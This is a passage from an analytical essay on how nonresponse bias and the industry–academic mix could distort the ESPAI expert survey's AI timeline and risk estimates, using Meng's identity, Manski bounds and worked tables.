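A larger payment may not be a better test, because it may not change who replies. Katja Grace wrote in the forum discussion under AI Impacts' announcement that the team had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". A critic doubted that the fall was statistically significant. A payment that had no effect would still be useless for the Heckman model, which needs response rates to differ.

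Reminders are more promising, since sending several roughly doubled the response rate in 2022. The team could send them to a random half of the list. With ESPAI's full list and response rates of 9% and 17%, this would reliably detect a bias of about seven years or more. It would provide no information about people who aren't on the list.

### Meng's identity

Written out, the three factors in Meng's identity are

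error = correlation × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × spread of opinion,

where *f* is the share of the population that answered. For ESPAI, *f* is 15% of the people contacted, which makes the middle term 2.4.

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. The table shows how wrong that figure could be, using the spread of answers among respondents to estimate the spread among everyone contacted.

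| Correlation between answering and giving at least 10% | Error in the 38% | Random sample with a similar typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 points | 1,800 people |
| 0.03 | 3.5 points | 200 people |
| 0.05 | 5.8 points | 70 people |
| 0.09 | 10.4 points | 22 people |

Even a correlation as small as 0.09 corresponds to a response rate of about 20% among worried researchers and 13% among the others. ESPAI found a larger difference in response rates between industry researchers and everyone else. The usual margin of error for 2,778 answers, just under two points, would not reflect the higher response rate among worried researchers.

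Inviting more people doesn't reduce the error if the same proportion reply, because *f* stays the same. O'Donovan and colleagues received more responses than ESPAI, but from only 4% of the people they contacted, so the same correlation would make the error in their survey about twice as large.

One critic in the forum discussion suggested inviting only 4,000 people and offering each $100. If 30% replied, the payments would total $120,000, slightly less than the critic estimated ESPAI had spent on payments. Random sampling error would grow from 1.8 points to about 2.7, but for a given correlation the selection error would shrink by more than a third. The change would be worthwhile if $100 doubled the response rate, but the earlier trial gives little reason to expect that.

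### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski is known for calculating bounds that require no assumptions about missing answers. The earlier range of 9% to 94%, for the share of researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, is an example. For those who give it at least a 10% chance, the bounds are about 6% (38% of the 15% who answered) and 91% (that 6% plus the 85% who did not answer).

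These bounds hold whatever the reason people didn't reply, but they are usually too wide to be useful because the distance between them equals the share of people who didn't reply. At a 15% response rate they are 85 points apart, whether the survey has 200 answers or 200,000. The forum critic noted that some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, but even a 60% rate would leave the bounds 40 points apart.

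The bounds on the headline year, when the combined forecast reaches 50%, are wider still. The curve for everyone contacted would be above 50% in 2023 if every non-respondent thought HLMI was already feasible, and would never reach 50% if they all thought it impossible. Without assumptions about the non-respondents, the answers of the 15% who responded therefore don't limit the date that the whole group would give.

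To get a narrower range, someone has to say how strongly opinion might affect response. Another commenter in the discussion under AI Impacts' announcement did this by asking how much likelier worried researchers would have to be to reply. If they are *k* times as likely as others, then

true odds = odds among respondents ÷ *k*.

The odds are the share who hold the view divided by the share who don't. For ESPAI's 38%, they are 0.61.

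| Worried researchers' chance of replying, compared with others' | True share among everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| One third | 65% |
| Two thirds | 48% |
| Equal | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 29% |
| Three times | 17% |

The commenter reasonably thought a threefold difference implausibly large, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI and the biggest differences between demographic groups were a factor of around 1.5. Workplace, which affects how busy people are and how much $50 means to them, changed the response rate by a factor of about 1.6. Worry about extinction would need a much stronger effect to bring the true share down to 17%. A range from 29% to 48% is therefore more believable than 6% to 91%, but it depends on a judgement that a critic could reject, and it applies only to the people contacted, not the whole field.

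### How large could the skew in timelines be?

The simplest estimate uses the earlier identity, in which a survey of academics alone misses the field's average by *w* times the belief gap. The gap in years must be measured between the groups' average probability curves, because plain averages of people's dates are almost meaningless. Adamczewski shows that when ESPAI asked in how many years HLMI would have a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310, mostly because of a few enormous answers. If the two groups' curves have similar slopes near 50%, the combined curve reaches 50% earlier than the academics' curve by about *w* times the number of years between the two groups' curves at that level.

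The table gives the number of years by which an academic survey's date would be later than the field's.

| Share of researchers in companies (*w*) | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 5 years | Gap of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 (hypothetical) | 0.5 (hypothetical) | 1.5 (hypothetical) |
| 0.3 | 0.6 (some support) | 1.5 (some support) | 4.5 (hypothetical) |
| 0.6 | 1.2 (weak support) | 3.0 (weak support) | 9.0 (hypothetical) |

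The evidence is best for the middle row. About three in ten of the authors Zhang and colleagues contacted had no academic post, and the regression from the same survey is compatible with gaps of two or five years, but also with none. In the bottom row, payroll records support a *w* of 0.6 for industry as a whole, but nobody has measured the beliefs of the many industry researchers who don't publish.

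The top row, where *w* is 0.1, might describe the frontier labs or a few large technology firms. Its figures are all hypothetical, because no survey has measured the gap for those employers. A 15-year gap is easier to believe for the labs than for industry as a whole, so the 1.5 years in the top row is more plausible than the 9.0 in the bottom row. The 9.0 would require hospital data scientists and bank engineers to expect HLMI 15 years sooner than professors do.

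ESPAI's skew should be smaller than the table suggests, because some of its respondents work in industry. If *s* is their share of the sample, the skew is (*w* − *s*) × gap. With *w* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.25, gaps of two, five and 15 years produce skews of 0.7, 1.8 and 5.3 years.

A more realistic calculation separates frontier labs from the rest of industry. Suppose the labs employ 5% of the field but supply 1% of ESPAI's respondents, and their staff expect HLMI 15 years sooner than academics do. Suppose also that other companies employ 55% of the field but supply 24% of respondents, and their staff expect HLMI two years sooner than academics do. ESPAI's date would then be about 1.2 years later than the field's (0.04 × 15 + 0.31 × 2).

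One or two years is therefore a reasonable central guess for ESPAI, but the data are consistent with a much wider range. The 2019 regression's interval for the gap runs from minus six years to 28. With the same *w* and *s*, that interval would put ESPAI's date anywhere from two years too early to ten years too late.

Even a ten-year skew would be smaller than the effect of some choices analysts make after a survey closes. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median of people's curves instead of the mean, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, and had very little confidence that using the median was.

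### Risk estimates could be off in either direction

The same arithmetic works for risk estimates, but nobody knows whether company researchers' average is higher or lower than academics'. ESPAI found the same median in both groups, but the means could still differ. With a hypothetical gap of five percentage points between the means, a survey of academics would misstate the field's mean by 0.5 points with *w* at 0.1, 1.5 points at 0.3 and three points at 0.6. It would understate the field's mean if the company mean were higher and overstate it if the company mean were lower.

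Question wording can matter just as much. AI Impacts reports a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean was 19.4% for the chance that this happens because humans can't control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the wording probably explains most of the three-point difference.
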